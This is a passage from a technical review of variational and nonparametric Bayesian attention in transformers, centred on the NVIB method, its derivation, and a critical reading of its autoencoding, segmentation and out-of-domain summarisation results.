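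### Where the vision-language model looks

An attention sink is an uninformative token that receives a large share of attention. Sun and colleagues count a layer as having a visual sink if one visual token receives more than 0.15 of the attention on average. In InternVL2.5, whose language model has 32 layers, the number of layers with a sink fell from 31 (96.9%) before fine-tuning to 15 (46.9%) after ordinary fine-tuning and 13 (40.6%) with their method.

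Sun and colleagues also compared attention with marked object locations in an image-captioning task. With their method, the correlation between attention accuracy and caption quality was 0.28, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. This correlation is still weak, and images that are easy to describe might produce both accurate attention and good captions.

Sun and colleagues' maps of the KL term tend to highlight the main objects, along with some patches at the image border. They interpret high values as more visual information, but the formula supports only the narrower reading that, at bright patches, the layer has shifted the value vector or set a noise level different from the prior's.

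### Unreliable variances in text classifiers

*Confidence Optimization for Probabilistic Encoding* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reliability of variances. Its classifier encodes a tweet with BERT or RoBERTa, predicts a mean and variance for each of 768 components, and compares a random draw from this distribution with a learned centre for each class. A draw far from the mean may be closer to the wrong centre. Large variances therefore make the classes harder to tell apart, but the model becomes effectively deterministic if the variances are tiny.

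They add a loss term that measures the distance from the mean to each class centre in units of σ and rewards confidence in the correct class. Because this can shrink the variances too far, something has to keep them up. The usual choice is a KL term with a standard Gaussian prior, but Xia and colleagues consider that prior unreliable and replace the KL term with

L = −(average of σ²),

which rewards variance directly. Without a prior, the objective is no longer a variational bound. It also has no natural stopping point. For a component that the classifier ignores, the KL term is lowest at a variance of 1, whereas the new term rewards growth without limit.

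On seven tweet-classification tasks with RoBERTa, the average score was 65.9 with the variance reward, 65.5 with the KL term and 65.4 with neither. Most of the difference between the first two comes from one task, detecting hate speech. These objectives should favour very different variances but give almost the same accuracy, so we can't judge from accuracy whether the variances are meaningful. Xia and colleagues do not test calibration or whether misclassified tweets have larger variances.

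### What a large variance means

A simple case shows what the ELBO rewards. Suppose a linear decoder multiplies a latent coordinate by a weight u and adds noise with variance 0.1, and the prior is a standard Gaussian. A result in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) then gives the best posterior variance as

σ² = 0.1 / (u² + 0.1).

The variance is 0.011 for u = 3 and 0.091 for u = 1. It is largest, at 1, when u = 0 and the decoder ignores the coordinate. *The ELBO of Variational Autoencoders Converges to a Sum of Three Entropies* (2020) similarly describes latent variables that stop contributing to the output and take on a high variance.

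The formula doesn't contain the input, so every example gets the same variance. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) found that letting the variance depend on the data makes no difference at the best solution of a linear model. In a nonlinear network, the variance can differ between inputs because the decoder's sensitivity does. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, approximate the training objective by a deterministic one that penalizes the decoder's derivatives, and *Embrace the Gap* (2022) links the best variance to those derivatives. A large variance on a hidden-state coordinate may therefore mean only that the rest of the network hardly uses it for this input, as with the attention noise in Heo and colleagues' model of patient records.

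The posterior variance also depends on an arbitrary scale if the prior is learned. For example, a unit with μ_q = 0.5, σ_q = 0.8, μ_p = 0.2 and σ_p = 1 has a KL term of 0.088. Doubling all four values doesn't change the KL term, and halving the decoder's weights to compensate keeps the output the same, but the posterior variance rises from 0.64 to 2.56. The original variational neuron, in Ruffenach's *Variational Distributional Neuron* (2026), avoided this problem with a fixed standard Gaussian prior.

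In the transformer version, the target band for latent energy could fix the scale, but only where training keeps the energy within that band. Two runs on 10,000 examples had third-layer energies of 551 and 14 but perplexities of 123.4 and 124.1, so the size of the latent values in that layer had almost no visible relation to prediction quality.

Ruffenach reports the KL terms and output weights, which helps identify layers that the model doesn't use. Neither shows that a larger σ_q means more doubt. The closest test is in the follow-up, where a controller combined several measures of disagreement and uncertainty in the predictions and abstained on 20 of 200 test cases. It predicted 17.8% of the other 180 tokens correctly, after extra sampling or added context for some of them. The same model's accuracy on the full validation set was 16.6%, and with only 180 answers, a difference this small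 could easily be chance.

A better test would redraw one hidden state at a time and measure how much the prediction changes, a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the latent variable. It would then check whether the states with the largest effects become more variable when the input is ambiguous or the answer is wrong.

### One Gaussian per position

Even a well-calibrated variance would not capture uncertainty about whether a position is needed at all, because the model has no variable for it. A layer that assigns one Gaussian to each position represents a twenty-token sentence with twenty Gaussians, whether the sentence is full of detail or repeats one phrase. If the posterior at one position collapses to its prior, that position still has a key and a value, and attention can still use them.

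Word embeddings raise a similar problem when a word has several meanings. *Learning the Dimensionality of Word Embeddings* (2015) describes an earlier model, AdaGram, that uses a Dirichlet process to learn how many vectors to give each word. Learning the number of vectors for a text requires a distribution over the whole set of vectors, including its size.

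## Embeddings as uncertain mixtures: the nonparametric variational information bottleneck

*A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (Henderson and Fehr, 2022) defines such a distribution for the embeddings that a transformer's encoder passes to its decoder. The method, NVIB, gives each embedding a learned count and removes those with a count of zero. "Nonparametric" means that the number of embeddings has no fixed limit, and the "information bottleneck" is a penalty on how much information the encoder passes on. A revised version, *A VAE for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, appeared in 2023. Fehr's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2025), gives the fullest account.

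### A set of vectors as a mixture

Attention gives the same output whatever the order of its input vectors, because any information about word order is inside the embeddings. It also accepts any number of vectors and gives them weights that sum to one. A mixture distribution has the same three properties. Henderson and Fehr therefore treat a set of embeddings as a mixture of points, a distribution that puts some probability on each embedding and none elsewhere.

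They first rewrite attention so that it operates in the space of the embeddings. The dot product of a query u′W_Q and a key zW_K equals the dot product of z with u = u′W_QW_Kᵀ. Attention then averages the embeddings zᵢ with weights proportional to exp(u · zᵢ / √d), where d is the number of components in a key, and multiplies the result by the value matrix.

### Attention as denoising

Suppose someone draws a vector v from the mixture, adds Gaussian noise with variance √d to each component, and reveals only the noisy result u. By Bayes' rule, the best guess at v is an average of the embeddings in which zᵢ has a weight proportional to

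πᵢ × exp(−‖u − zᵢ‖² / 2√d),

where πᵢ is the probability of zᵢ in the mixture. Henderson and Fehr call this calculation denoising attention. They prove that it equals standard attention if πᵢ is proportional to exp(‖zᵢ‖² / 2√d).

The proof expands the squared distance into ‖u‖² − 2u · zᵢ + ‖zᵢ‖², which splits the exponential into three factors:

exp(u · zᵢ / √d) × exp(−‖zᵢ‖² / 2√d) × exp(−‖u‖² / 2√d).

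Multiplying by πᵢ cancels the second factor. The third is the same for every embedding, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. Only exp(u · zᵢ / √d) remains, as in the softmax.

The "river bank" example from the first section shows the same thing in numbers. In that example, √d is 2, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys can serve as the embeddings.

| Position | Squared length | Prior weight π | Squared distance from query | Likelihood | Posterior weight |
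|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.274 | 6 | 0.223 | 0.090 |
| river | 4 | 0.452 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.665 |
| bank | 2 | 0.274 | 2 | 0.607 | 0.245 |

The last column matches the attention weights computed with the softmax.

*Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) describes this as a constructive proof of exact equivalence, but the equivalence is algebraic. The prior gives long vectors more weight only because this makes the terms cancel, so the proof doesn't show that a trained transformer is removing noise. The equivalence is useful in practice because denoising attention also works with other mixtures. With equal prior weights, for example, the three posterior weights become 0.122, 0.547 and 0.331. The mixture can also be continuous, which standard attention does not allow.

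### The Dirichlet process

A Bayesian treatment needs a probability distribution over mixtures. The Dirichlet process provides one, and each draw from it is a mixture of infinitely many points. Its two parameters are a base distribution G₀, from which the points' locations are drawn, and a positive concentration α₀, which controls how evenly the points share the weight.

One way to generate the weights is to break pieces off a stick of length 1. If the first break takes 60% of the stick, the second takes half of what is left and the third takes 70% of the rest, the first three weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.14, and the remaining points share 0.06. With α₀ = 1, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, so a few points usually dominate. With α₀ = 100, each break takes about 1% on average, so the weight spreads over many points.

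The Dirichlet process is also easy to update. Suppose α₀ is 1 and we draw five observations from an unknown mixture, four at point a and one at point b. The posterior is another Dirichlet process, with concentration 1 + 5 = 6. Its base distribution puts weight 4/6 on a, 1/6 on b and 1/6 on the original G₀, which represents points not yet seen.

### Pseudo-counts from the encoder

NVIB uses the same update, but the observations come from the encoder. For each token, the encoder outputs a pseudo-count αᵢ, which can be any non-negative number, and a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ in place of the exact point. The prior adds one more component, a standard Gaussian with a count of 1.

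Suppose a three-token sentence gets pseudo-counts of 4, 1 and 0. The prior adds 1, for a total of 6, so the expected weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 0 for the tokens and 1/6 for the prior component. The third token's vector has no weight in any draw, so the decoder cannot attend to it, whatever the query is. Counts can be exactly zero because the encoder computes them with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

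The total count also determines how much the weights vary between draws. In the example, the first weight has a standard deviation of 0.18. With pseudo-counts of 40, 10 and 0, its mean would be 0.78 and its standard deviation 0.06. The encoder can set a different noise level for each sentence, whereas in Bayesian attention modules the designer sets a single level for all inputs.

### Sampling without choosing a component

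Training needs a finite sample. Henderson and Fehr point out that if both the true posterior and its approximation produced infinite mixtures, the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood would also be infinite. They therefore limit the number of vectors in each mixture based on the sentence's length. They set no overall limit because sentences can be any length.

The obvious way to sample would be to pick a component at random and then draw a vector from its Gaussian, but picking a component is a discrete choice with no exact reparameterisation. Henderson and Fehr avoid it by noting that, in an infinite Dirichlet process, every component contributes infinitely many points. The components differ only in how much weight their points have. They prove that the following procedure gives the same distribution in the infinite case:

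1. Draw the total weight of every component from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts.
2. Divide each component's weight among its own vectors with another Dirichlet draw.
3. Draw those vectors from the component's Gaussian.

All of these choices are continuous. Fehr tried one, two and five vectors per component and found no significant difference. The main experiments therefore use one, which makes the second step unnecessary.

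As in Dirichlet attention, the weights are gamma variables divided by their total. NVIB approximates each gamma draw in one of two ways, depending on the count:

(uαΓ(α))^(1/α) for α below 0.6363

α + √α ε for larger α

Here u is uniform between 0 and 1 and ε is standard Gaussian. The two approximations have the same average error at a count of 0.6363. For three components with counts 4, 1 and 1, ε values of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 give gamma variables of 5, 0.6 and 1.2, which normalize to weights of 0.74, 0.09 and 0.18.

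The Gaussian approximation can give negative numbers, which the model sets to zero, although a true gamma variable is never zero. For a component with a count of 1, including the prior component, this happens whenever ε is below −1, so the component disappears completely in 16% of training draws.

### The two KL terms

The training loss is

L = L_R + λ_D L_D + λ_G L_G,

where L_R is the negative log-likelihood of the sentence given the sampled mixture. L_D compares the posterior's mixture weights with the prior's, and L_G does the same for the Gaussians.

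For these comparisons, Henderson and Fehr raise the prior's count from 1 to P = 1 + nα^Δ, where n is the number of tokens and α^Δ is set by hand. The prior component in the posterior keeps its count of 1, so the encoder can give the tokens a total count of nα^Δ without any penalty from L_D. They found that the higher prior count made training more stable and helped prevent posterior collapse.

Let A be the posterior's total count and K the number of sampled vectors. Then

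L_D = log Γ(A) − log Γ(P) + (A − P)(ψ(A/K) − ψ(A)) + K(log Γ(P/K) − log Γ(A/K))

L_G = K Σᵢ (αᵢ/A) KL(Gaussian i ‖ standard Gaussian),

where ψ is the derivative of log Γ.

Both formulas are approximations, because the exact divergence depends on how many vectors come from each component, and averaging L_D over all the possibilities is intractable. Henderson and Fehr instead use the expected number, Kαᵢ/A. As a result, a token with a count of zero adds nothing to L_G, whereas the exact formula would penalise its Gaussian even though the decoder never uses it. But the sampler draws the same number of vectors from every component, so the loss is not the exact divergence for the mixtures used in training, and it isn't guaranteed to give a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

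In the three-token example, A is 6 and K is 4. If α^Δ = 0.4, then P is 2.2 and L_D is 0.75. Fehr describes L_D as making the counts smaller and sparser. According to *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026), which uses the same layer to protect private text, L_D encourages some counts to reach zero. The formula only partly supports these descriptions, because it depends on the total count but not on how the tokens share it. L_D is 0.75 for counts of 4, 1 and 0, and also for three equal counts of 1.67. If A is below P, L_D pushes the total up.

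The zeros must therefore arise indirectly, and noise is one likely reason. If L_D holds the average count near 0.4 and all tokens have that count, each token's gamma variable falls below 1% of its mean in about a tenth of draws, so the decoder could not rely on any of the vectors. A few vectors with larger counts would be more reliable, so training would favor an encoder that concentrates the total count in them.

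L_G limits what each vector contains by pulling its mean towards 0 and its standard deviation towards 1. Because this prior is fixed, the variances don't have the arbitrary scale that a learned prior can produce. But L_G has very little influence in practice. Fehr divides λ_D by the sentence length, and λ_G by the sentence length and the number of components in a vector. Before this division, the best settings were 1 for λ_D and 0.001 for λ_G. With 256 components, L_D therefore has 256,000 times the weight of L_G, whereas the ELBO would weight them equally. As a result, the learned standard deviations are not those of an ordinary variational posterior.

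### Attention in training and at test time

During training, the decoder attends to the sampled vectors with the scores

u · zᵢ / √d + log πᵢ − ‖zᵢ‖² / 2√d,

followed by the usual softmax. The only change from standard attention is the two terms added to each score. If πᵢ is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the vector's attention weight is zero.

At test time, the decoder uses the average of all possible samples, which is the base distribution of the posterior, a mixture of Gaussians. Denoising attention has an exact formula for this case. The weight of component i is proportional to its count times the density at u of a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance √d + σᵢ². The vector it contributes is not μᵢ itself but a compromise between μᵢ and the query:

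(σᵢ²u + √d μᵢ) / (σᵢ² + √d).

The next table applies this to the three-token sentence in one dimension, with √d = 2, a query of 2, and invented means and variances.

| Component | Count | Mean | Variance | Attention weight | Contributed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.00 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | not used |
| Prior | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

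The output is 0.96. Token 2 gets the most attention despite its lower count because its mean matches the query. The more uncertain a component is, the closer its contribution is to the query, so a very uncertain component gives the decoder little information beyond the query.

This calculation is deterministic, so the model gives no spread of predictions at test time. The total count, which sets the noise in training, then matters only through the prior component's share. A user could keep sampling at test time to get a spread, but the autoencoder experiments don't test whether that spread is larger for sentences that the model gets wrong.

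The test-time formula also applies only to single-head attention. Fehr later extended it to multi-head attention, which made it possible to use NVIB in pretrained transformers.

### Rebuilding sentences from fewer vectors

The nonparametric variational autoencoder (NVAE) is a transformer that learns to reproduce its input sentence, with NVIB between its encoder and decoder. Most of Fehr's experiments used Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text with 77,000 training sentences of 5 to 50 tokens. The encoder and decoder had two layers each and about 19 million parameters in total.

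The three kinds of baseline all used ordinary Gaussian latent variables. One kept a Gaussian for every token. Another pooled the whole sentence into a single vector. The "stride" models followed a fixed rule, keeping vectors at regular intervals, such as every fourth one, and dropping the rest.

In the table, BLEU measures how closely the output matches the original sentence. Fehr trained each model five times, chose the run that did best on the validation data and evaluated it on the test set. The last column averages the validation results of all five runs.

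| Model | Vectors kept, best run | BLEU, best run | BLEU, average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for every token | 100% | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Stride, every second vector | 50% | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Stride, every fourth vector | 25% | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Stride, every fifth vector | 20% | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| One pooled vector | one vector | 48.9 | 46.4 |
| NVAE, α^Δ = 0.75 | 34% | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| NVAE, α^Δ = 0.4 | 28% | 96.0 | 83.9 |
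| NVAE, α^Δ = 0.3 | 19% | 75.8 | 67.0 |

The best NVAE runs scored well above the average. One dropped 72% of the vectors and still scored 96.0. With α^Δ = 0.4, the average run kept 23% of the vectors and scored 83.9, with a standard deviation of 14.6 between runs. The stride model that kept 25% scored 88.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. With α^Δ = 0.5, the average NVAE run kept 27% and scored 92.8. Learning which vectors to keep therefore worked about as well as keeping them at regular intervals, but much less reliably. In the 2022 experiments, which used smaller models and shorter sentences, Henderson and Fehr found no NVAE setting that matched the stride models on average.

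NVIB controls how many vectors remain. Raising α^Δ from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1 increased the average share of vectors kept from 11% to 27% and then to 50%. When Fehr switched off both KL terms, the model kept every vector and reconstructed sentences as well as an ordinary transformer does. The model also kept more vectors for longer sentences. Comparing repetitive and detailed sentences of the same length would test more directly whether the number of vectors depends on content.

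Fehr then trained a model with about 76 million parameters on Wikitext-103, which has 3.6 million training sentences. The NVAE kept 15% of the vectors and scored 99.51, while a stride model that kept 20% scored 99.52. Even the single pooled vector reached 97.42, so a larger model can store most of a sentence in one vector, and the number of vectors is a weaker indication of how much information they contain.

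The model can drop a word's vector and still keep information about the word, because the encoder's self-attention has already mixed information between positions. This is how the decoder can reproduce nearly every word from a quarter of the vectors. Fehr examined this mixing in the stride models by adding noise to one vector at a time. When the model kept every second vector, the noise mostly changed words near that vector's position. When it kept every fourth, there was no clear link between the vector's position and the words that changed. The positions of the surviving vectors therefore don't reliably show which words matter.

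### Generation scores that are too good

A variational autoencoder can also generate new text. The NVAE draws a sentence length from the training data, samples a mixture from the prior for that length, and decodes it. Fehr measured the quality of the generated text with a separate language model. Forward perplexity is computed on generated sentences using a model trained on real text, and a low value should indicate fluent text. Reverse perplexity is computed on real text using a model trained on generated sentences, and a low value should indicate varied text.

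On Wikitext-2, the best NVAE run with α^Δ = 0.4 had a forward perplexity of 1.01 and a reverse perplexity of 1.03, slightly better than the best stride model's 1.03 and 1.05. These can't be ordinary next-word perplexities, because a reverse perplexity of 1.03 would mean that a model trained on generated text typically gave each token of an unseen Wikipedia sentence a probability of 0.97, including unpredictable names and dates.

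The generated sentences are also far from fluent. One sample from the larger NVAE begins "newport horse said various connor tatiana". The scores probably don't reflect this because the scoring model had access to the tokens it was meant to predict. Fehr describes it as a transformer with the same configuration as the main models but without NVIB, and such a model takes the complete sentence as input before reproducing it. Whatever the cause, the scores aren't evidence that the NVAE generates good text, and the small differences between models can't be used to rank them.

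### Mixing two sentences

If a latent space is smooth, moving gradually from one sentence's representation to another's should give sensible sentences in between. With sets of vectors, it isn't obvious which vector in one set should be paired with which in the other. The baselines pair them by position and fill the shorter set with zeros. NVIB needs no pairing, because the decoder can read the combined mixture

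τF₁ + (1 − τ)F₂,

where F₁ and F₂ are the two sentences' mixtures and τ runs from 0 to 1.

Fehr tested this with the Wikitext-103 models. The table gives the share of outputs that differed from both original sentences.

| Model | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for every token | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| One pooled vector | 57% | 99% | 57% |
| Stride, every fifth vector | 4% | 100% | 4% |
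| NVAE | 88% | 89% | 88% |

Most baselines return one of the original sentences until the two are nearly balanced, whereas the NVAE usually produces a new sentence at all three settings. Fehr takes this as evidence of a smoother latent space. Another possible reason for the result is that the mixture always contains both sentences' vectors. Moving τ from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the difference between their attention scores by only 2.2, which a strong match with the query can outweigh. The decoder can therefore take words from each sentence at any of these settings.

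The example interpolations look more like splicing than a gradual change of meaning. Halfway between a sentence about flood damage and one about telling two species apart, the NVAE produced "no the species can be distinguished by a number of characteristics". Fehr also reports that the NVAE's interpolations had the lowest forward perplexity, but that measure is doubtful, and all the models scored between 1.0000001 and 1.003.

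## What the nonparametric bottleneck shows in trained and pretrained transformers

Henderson and Fehr's autoencoder used NVIB once, between the encoder and the decoder. Later work puts it inside the encoder, adds it to pretrained models without further training, fine-tunes models with it, and uses its noise to protect private text.

### From characters towards words

In *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023) trained a character-level transformer on Wikitext-2. They deleted 10% of the characters at random and trained the model to reproduce the original text. The encoder had six layers with one attention head each, and NVIB replaced ordinary self-attention in the last three. The decoder had only two layers, so that it couldn't make up for a poor encoder.

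In this version, a vector's pseudo-count in one layer is its pseudo-count in the layer below multiplied by a learned positive factor, so a vector that loses weight early tends to stay weak. Because this product never reaches zero, at test time the model drops any vector whose pseudo-count is below 0.1. The weight on the KL terms increases from layer to layer, which lets lower layers use many vectors and pushes higher layers to use fewer.

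The lowest NVIB layer kept about 99% of the vectors, and the last layer kept about 35%. Behjati and colleagues show attention maps for five sentences, such as "Whatever you are, be a good one." In the lowest NVIB layer, each character attends mostly to its neighbours. In the last layer, groups of adjacent characters attend to the same surviving vector, and many of these groups look like words or parts of words.

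The size of the groups depends on the strength of the penalty, and the groups correspond to words only at some settings. With stronger penalties, the characters merged into fewer vectors, until a single vector represented the whole sentence. Training also often ended with a single vector when Behjati and colleagues applied NVIB only to the last layer.

The published loss also contains an error. The term L_D, which is supposed to reduce the counts, cancels to zero for any counts. The formula is written for one sampled vector in total, but the model samples one per component, so the error is probably in the write-up and not in the experiment.

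### Scoring the match with words

Five attention maps can't show how often the groups match words, so Behjati and colleagues also scored the last layer on the whole validation set. For each character, they found the position that received the most attention. A run of adjacent characters with the same top position counts as a segment. An algorithm then pairs segments with words one to one so that they share as many characters as possible, and each pair gets

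precision = shared characters / length of segment

recall = shared characters / length of word.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the segment for "good" is "go", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If the segment is "good" plus the following space, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89.

| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 95.5 | 56.5 | 64.5 |
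| With NVIB | 85.2 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

The ordinary transformer's segments are mostly one or two characters long, so they nearly always fall inside a word but cover little of it. NVIB's segments are longer and cover much more. The improvement is large, but the measure is lenient because it doesn't penalize leftover segments. Cutting text into four-character blocks, regardless of word boundaries, gives an F1 of 0.72 on "Whatever you are, be a good one." and 0.58 on "I think therefore I am." (not counting punctuation as part of a word). Fixed blocks would have been a better baseline than the ordinary transformer, whose training doesn't encourage grouping.

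### What the layers encode

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's frozen embeddings to test what information they contain. In one test, probes on the last layer classified short scientific texts into 20 sub-areas of a subject. NVIB raised the F1 score from 42.3 to 44.5 in computer science, from 44.0 to 47.1 in mathematics and from 48.8 to 52.3 in physics.

A second set of probes tested grammar in all six layers. The table gives percent accuracy for the first layer, where both models have ordinary attention, and for the last layer. Three other tests in the same collection were too hard for both character-level models.

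| Property | Transformer, layer 1 | NVIB model, layer 1 | Transformer, layer 6 | NVIB model, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 73.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Subject singular or plural | 65.0 | 72.9 | 76.8 | 80.4 |
| Object singular or plural | 65.0 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 82.1 |
| Pattern of main phrases | 28.8 | 33.2 | 42.1 | 57.7 |
| Depth of syntax tree | 22.0 | 23.5 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
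| Adjacent words swapped? | 50.1 | 50.1 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| Clauses swapped? | 50.2 | 50.4 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| Average | 50.6 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 64.4 |

The average advantage is 5.1 points in the last layer, but it is just as large in the first, which has no bottleneck. NVIB could affect the first layer through the gradients that pass down during training, but longer training is a simpler explanation. Behjati and colleagues stopped training both models at the same validation loss, which took 2,500 steps for the ordinary transformer and 8,000 for the NVIB model.

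The results for the pattern of main phrases are harder to explain by longer training alone. In the NVIB model, accuracy on this test rises from 44.5% in layer 3 to 52.9% in layer 4, the first layer with NVIB, while in the ordinary transformer it rises only from 42.6% to 43.7%. The compressed layers seem to encode more about sentence structure.

Behjati and colleagues also swapped, deleted, inserted and substituted characters in the input. In their plots, the NVIB model's reconstructions deteriorate less than the ordinary model's, and the gap widens as the noise increases. They attribute this to compression. However, the NVIB model also trained on more than three times as many batches of text with missing characters. Separating the effect of compression from that of extra training would require a baseline trained for equally long.

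### Converting a pretrained model

*Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, by Fehr and Henderson, starts from models that had never used NVIB. Denoising attention reproduces ordinary attention exactly if every embedding is a point with the right weight. Fehr and Henderson therefore add NVIB layers whose parameters they set by formula instead of training. For a token with embedding z, the layer outputs

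μ = z

σ = τ_σ σ_p

α = exp(‖z‖² / 2√d + ετ_α).

Here d is the number of components in a key, and ε is the standard deviation of ‖z‖² / 2√d over the training tokens. Two settings, τ_σ and τ_α, control the uncertainty. With τ_σ close to zero and τ_α = 10, the Gaussians shrink almost to points and the prior component gets almost no weight. Fehr and Henderson call this the identity initialisation. It left the outputs of two summarisation models and two translation models unchanged.

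The prior component takes its mean and standard deviation σ_p from the embeddings that the model produces on its own training text, instead of being a standard Gaussian. Its log count is the average of ‖z‖² / 2√d. This "empirical prior" takes little compute, since about 200 training examples were enough. A prior computed from text in the target domain did no better.

### What the added uncertainty changes

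Fehr and Henderson regularise the model by raising τ_σ or lowering τ_α. The formulas suggest that both changes have much the same effect, at least in the encoder of BART, the summarisation model.

When τ_σ is close to zero, a token's attention score is its ordinary score plus ετ_α. The prior component's score hardly depends on the query, because the average embedding is close to zero. The component's log count of about 7 nearly cancels the penalty of about 6.4 that denoising attention applies to its larger variance, so the component acts much like one extra position with a fixed score of about −ετ_α. The vector it contributes is about 1.2% of the query, so attention to it mostly weakens the layer's output.

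In the "river bank" example, the scores were 0, 2 and 1, and the output was (0.755, 0.335). Suppose ετ_α is −2, so the extra position has a score of 2. The weights on the original three positions become 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15, and the extra position gets 0.40. If we ignore the small contribution from the query, the output shrinks to about (0.45, 0.20).

Raising τ_σ to 0.5, the highest value searched for BART, gives each encoder token a variance of about 0.025. Only 0.3% of the token's contribution then comes from the query, so the token's content barely changes. But the token's score falls by about 1.6 relative to the prior component's, which again moves attention away from the text.

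The published attention maps fit this account because weight moves from punctuation and similar tokens to the prior component. The maps come from one shortened news article, and Fehr and Henderson chose the layers where the shift was most visible.

### Summaries and translations outside the training domain

Fehr and Henderson tested two BART models, each with about 406 million parameters. One was trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum), and the other to reproduce the longer highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The other test sets contain professional news summaries (Curation Corpus), chat dialogues (SAMSum) and how-to articles (WikiHow). ROUGE-L scores a summary from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference summary.

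| Test set | XSum model | XSum model with NVIB | CNN model | CNN model with NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 36.42 | 36.25 | 13.12 | 13.99 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 16.61 | 19.42 | 29.99 | 29.33 |
| Curation Corpus | 14.37 | 17.61 | 24.99 | 25.04 |
| SAMSum | 18.33 | 21.94 | 22.42 | 22.60 |
| WikiHow | 13.43 | 15.25 | 9.26 | 9.41 |

The XSum model improved by 1.8 to 3.6 points outside its own domain. The CNN model gained 0.87 points on XSum and at most 0.18 elsewhere. In translation from English into German and French, scores rose by 0.14 to 0.51 BLEU in five of six out-of-domain tests and fell by 0.07 in the sixth.

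The method updates no parameters, but it uses labelled data from the new domain. For each test set, Fehr and Henderson tried 50 random combinations of six settings for summarisation, or 100 for translation, and kept the one with the best validation score. The summarisation validation sets contain about 800 to 13,400 examples. On CNN/Daily Mail itself, the chosen settings raised the CNN model's validation score by 0.24 but lowered its test score by 0.66. The CNN model's smallest gains and the translation gains are therefore weak evidence, but the XSum model's gains are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

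Part of the XSum model's improvement comes from longer summaries. On the Curation Corpus validation set, reference summaries average 85 words. The original model wrote 19 words on average and the regularised one 28. A 19-word summary can't score above about 37 against an 85-word reference, even if every word matches, while a 28-word summary can reach about 50. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average length rose from 21 to 31 words, against 58 in the references. Fehr and Henderson note that on these two datasets the regularised model was no better than the original at adapting its summary length to individual references.

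Length explains less on SAMSum, where scores rose the most even though the summaries became slightly shorter and moved further from the average reference length. On this dataset, the regularised model was better at giving longer summaries to dialogues with longer references.

### Are pretrained transformers implicitly Bayesian?

In the 2023 preprint of *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, Fehr and Henderson took these results as support for the hypothesis that pretrained transformers "are implicitly NV Bayesian models", where NV means nonparametric variational. In the 2024 conference version, they made the weaker claim that such models accurately characterise how pretrained embeddings represent information.

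They argue that the pretrained model has already learned which information is unreliable. Adding uncertainty removes that information first, so the model stays accurate on familiar data. Accuracy on unfamiliar data can rise, because some of the removed information was overfitted to the training domain.

The identity initialisation can't support this argument, because it would also leave an untrained transformer unchanged. Any evidence has to come from what happens when the uncertainty increases.

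On familiar data, Fehr and Henderson found a range of settings at which the model wrote different summaries of about the same quality. One would expect this if the noise removed only unreliable details, but also if many summaries of an article are equally good and a mild disturbance selects a different one.

The improvement on unfamiliar data is more informative, but generic regularisation could also explain it. Weakening the attention output might help a model that has specialised too narrowly, whether or not its embeddings encode uncertainty. Fehr and Henderson compared their method with quantisation, which rounds the model's parameters to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed the out-of-domain summarisation scores by between −0.32 and +0.10, so not every disturbance helps. But quantisation is a weak test of the regularisation explanation, because it acts on the parameters instead of the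 attention weights and had no settings tuned on the new domain.

A closer comparison would add one extra position to each attention layer, with a value of zero and a fixed score, and tune that score on the same validation data. This changes attention in nearly the same way but uses no distribution over embeddings. If it gave the same gains, the Bayesian interpretation would not be needed to explain them. Tuning the decoder's preference for longer outputs would show how much of the improvement comes from output length.

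Fehr and Henderson also infer that a component of an embedding carries information in proportion to how far it lies from its training average, measured in standard deviations. Their experiments hardly test this, since the largest variances they tried changed the encoder's token contributions by a fraction of a percent. Shuffling the empirical variances among the components would be a test, since performance should get worse if the pattern of variances matters.

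### Fine-tuning with the bottleneck

Training can also start from the converted model. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Fehr, Henderson and nine colleagues, trains a pretrained model further with the NVIB penalties switched on. Fehr's thesis reports five sets of tests: speech from unfamiliar sources, text from unfamiliar sources, predicting missing links in graphs, classifying images from a few examples, and recognising private images. Fehr concludes that NVIB improves performance on unfamiliar data in speech, text, graph and vision benchmarks.

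Unlike the earlier versions, the method simplifies denoising attention, limits the size of the counts and learns the prior along with the rest of the model. The model can therefore lower the KL terms by moving the prior instead of removing information, so better performance on unfamiliar data does not by itself show that the bottleneck worked by compression.

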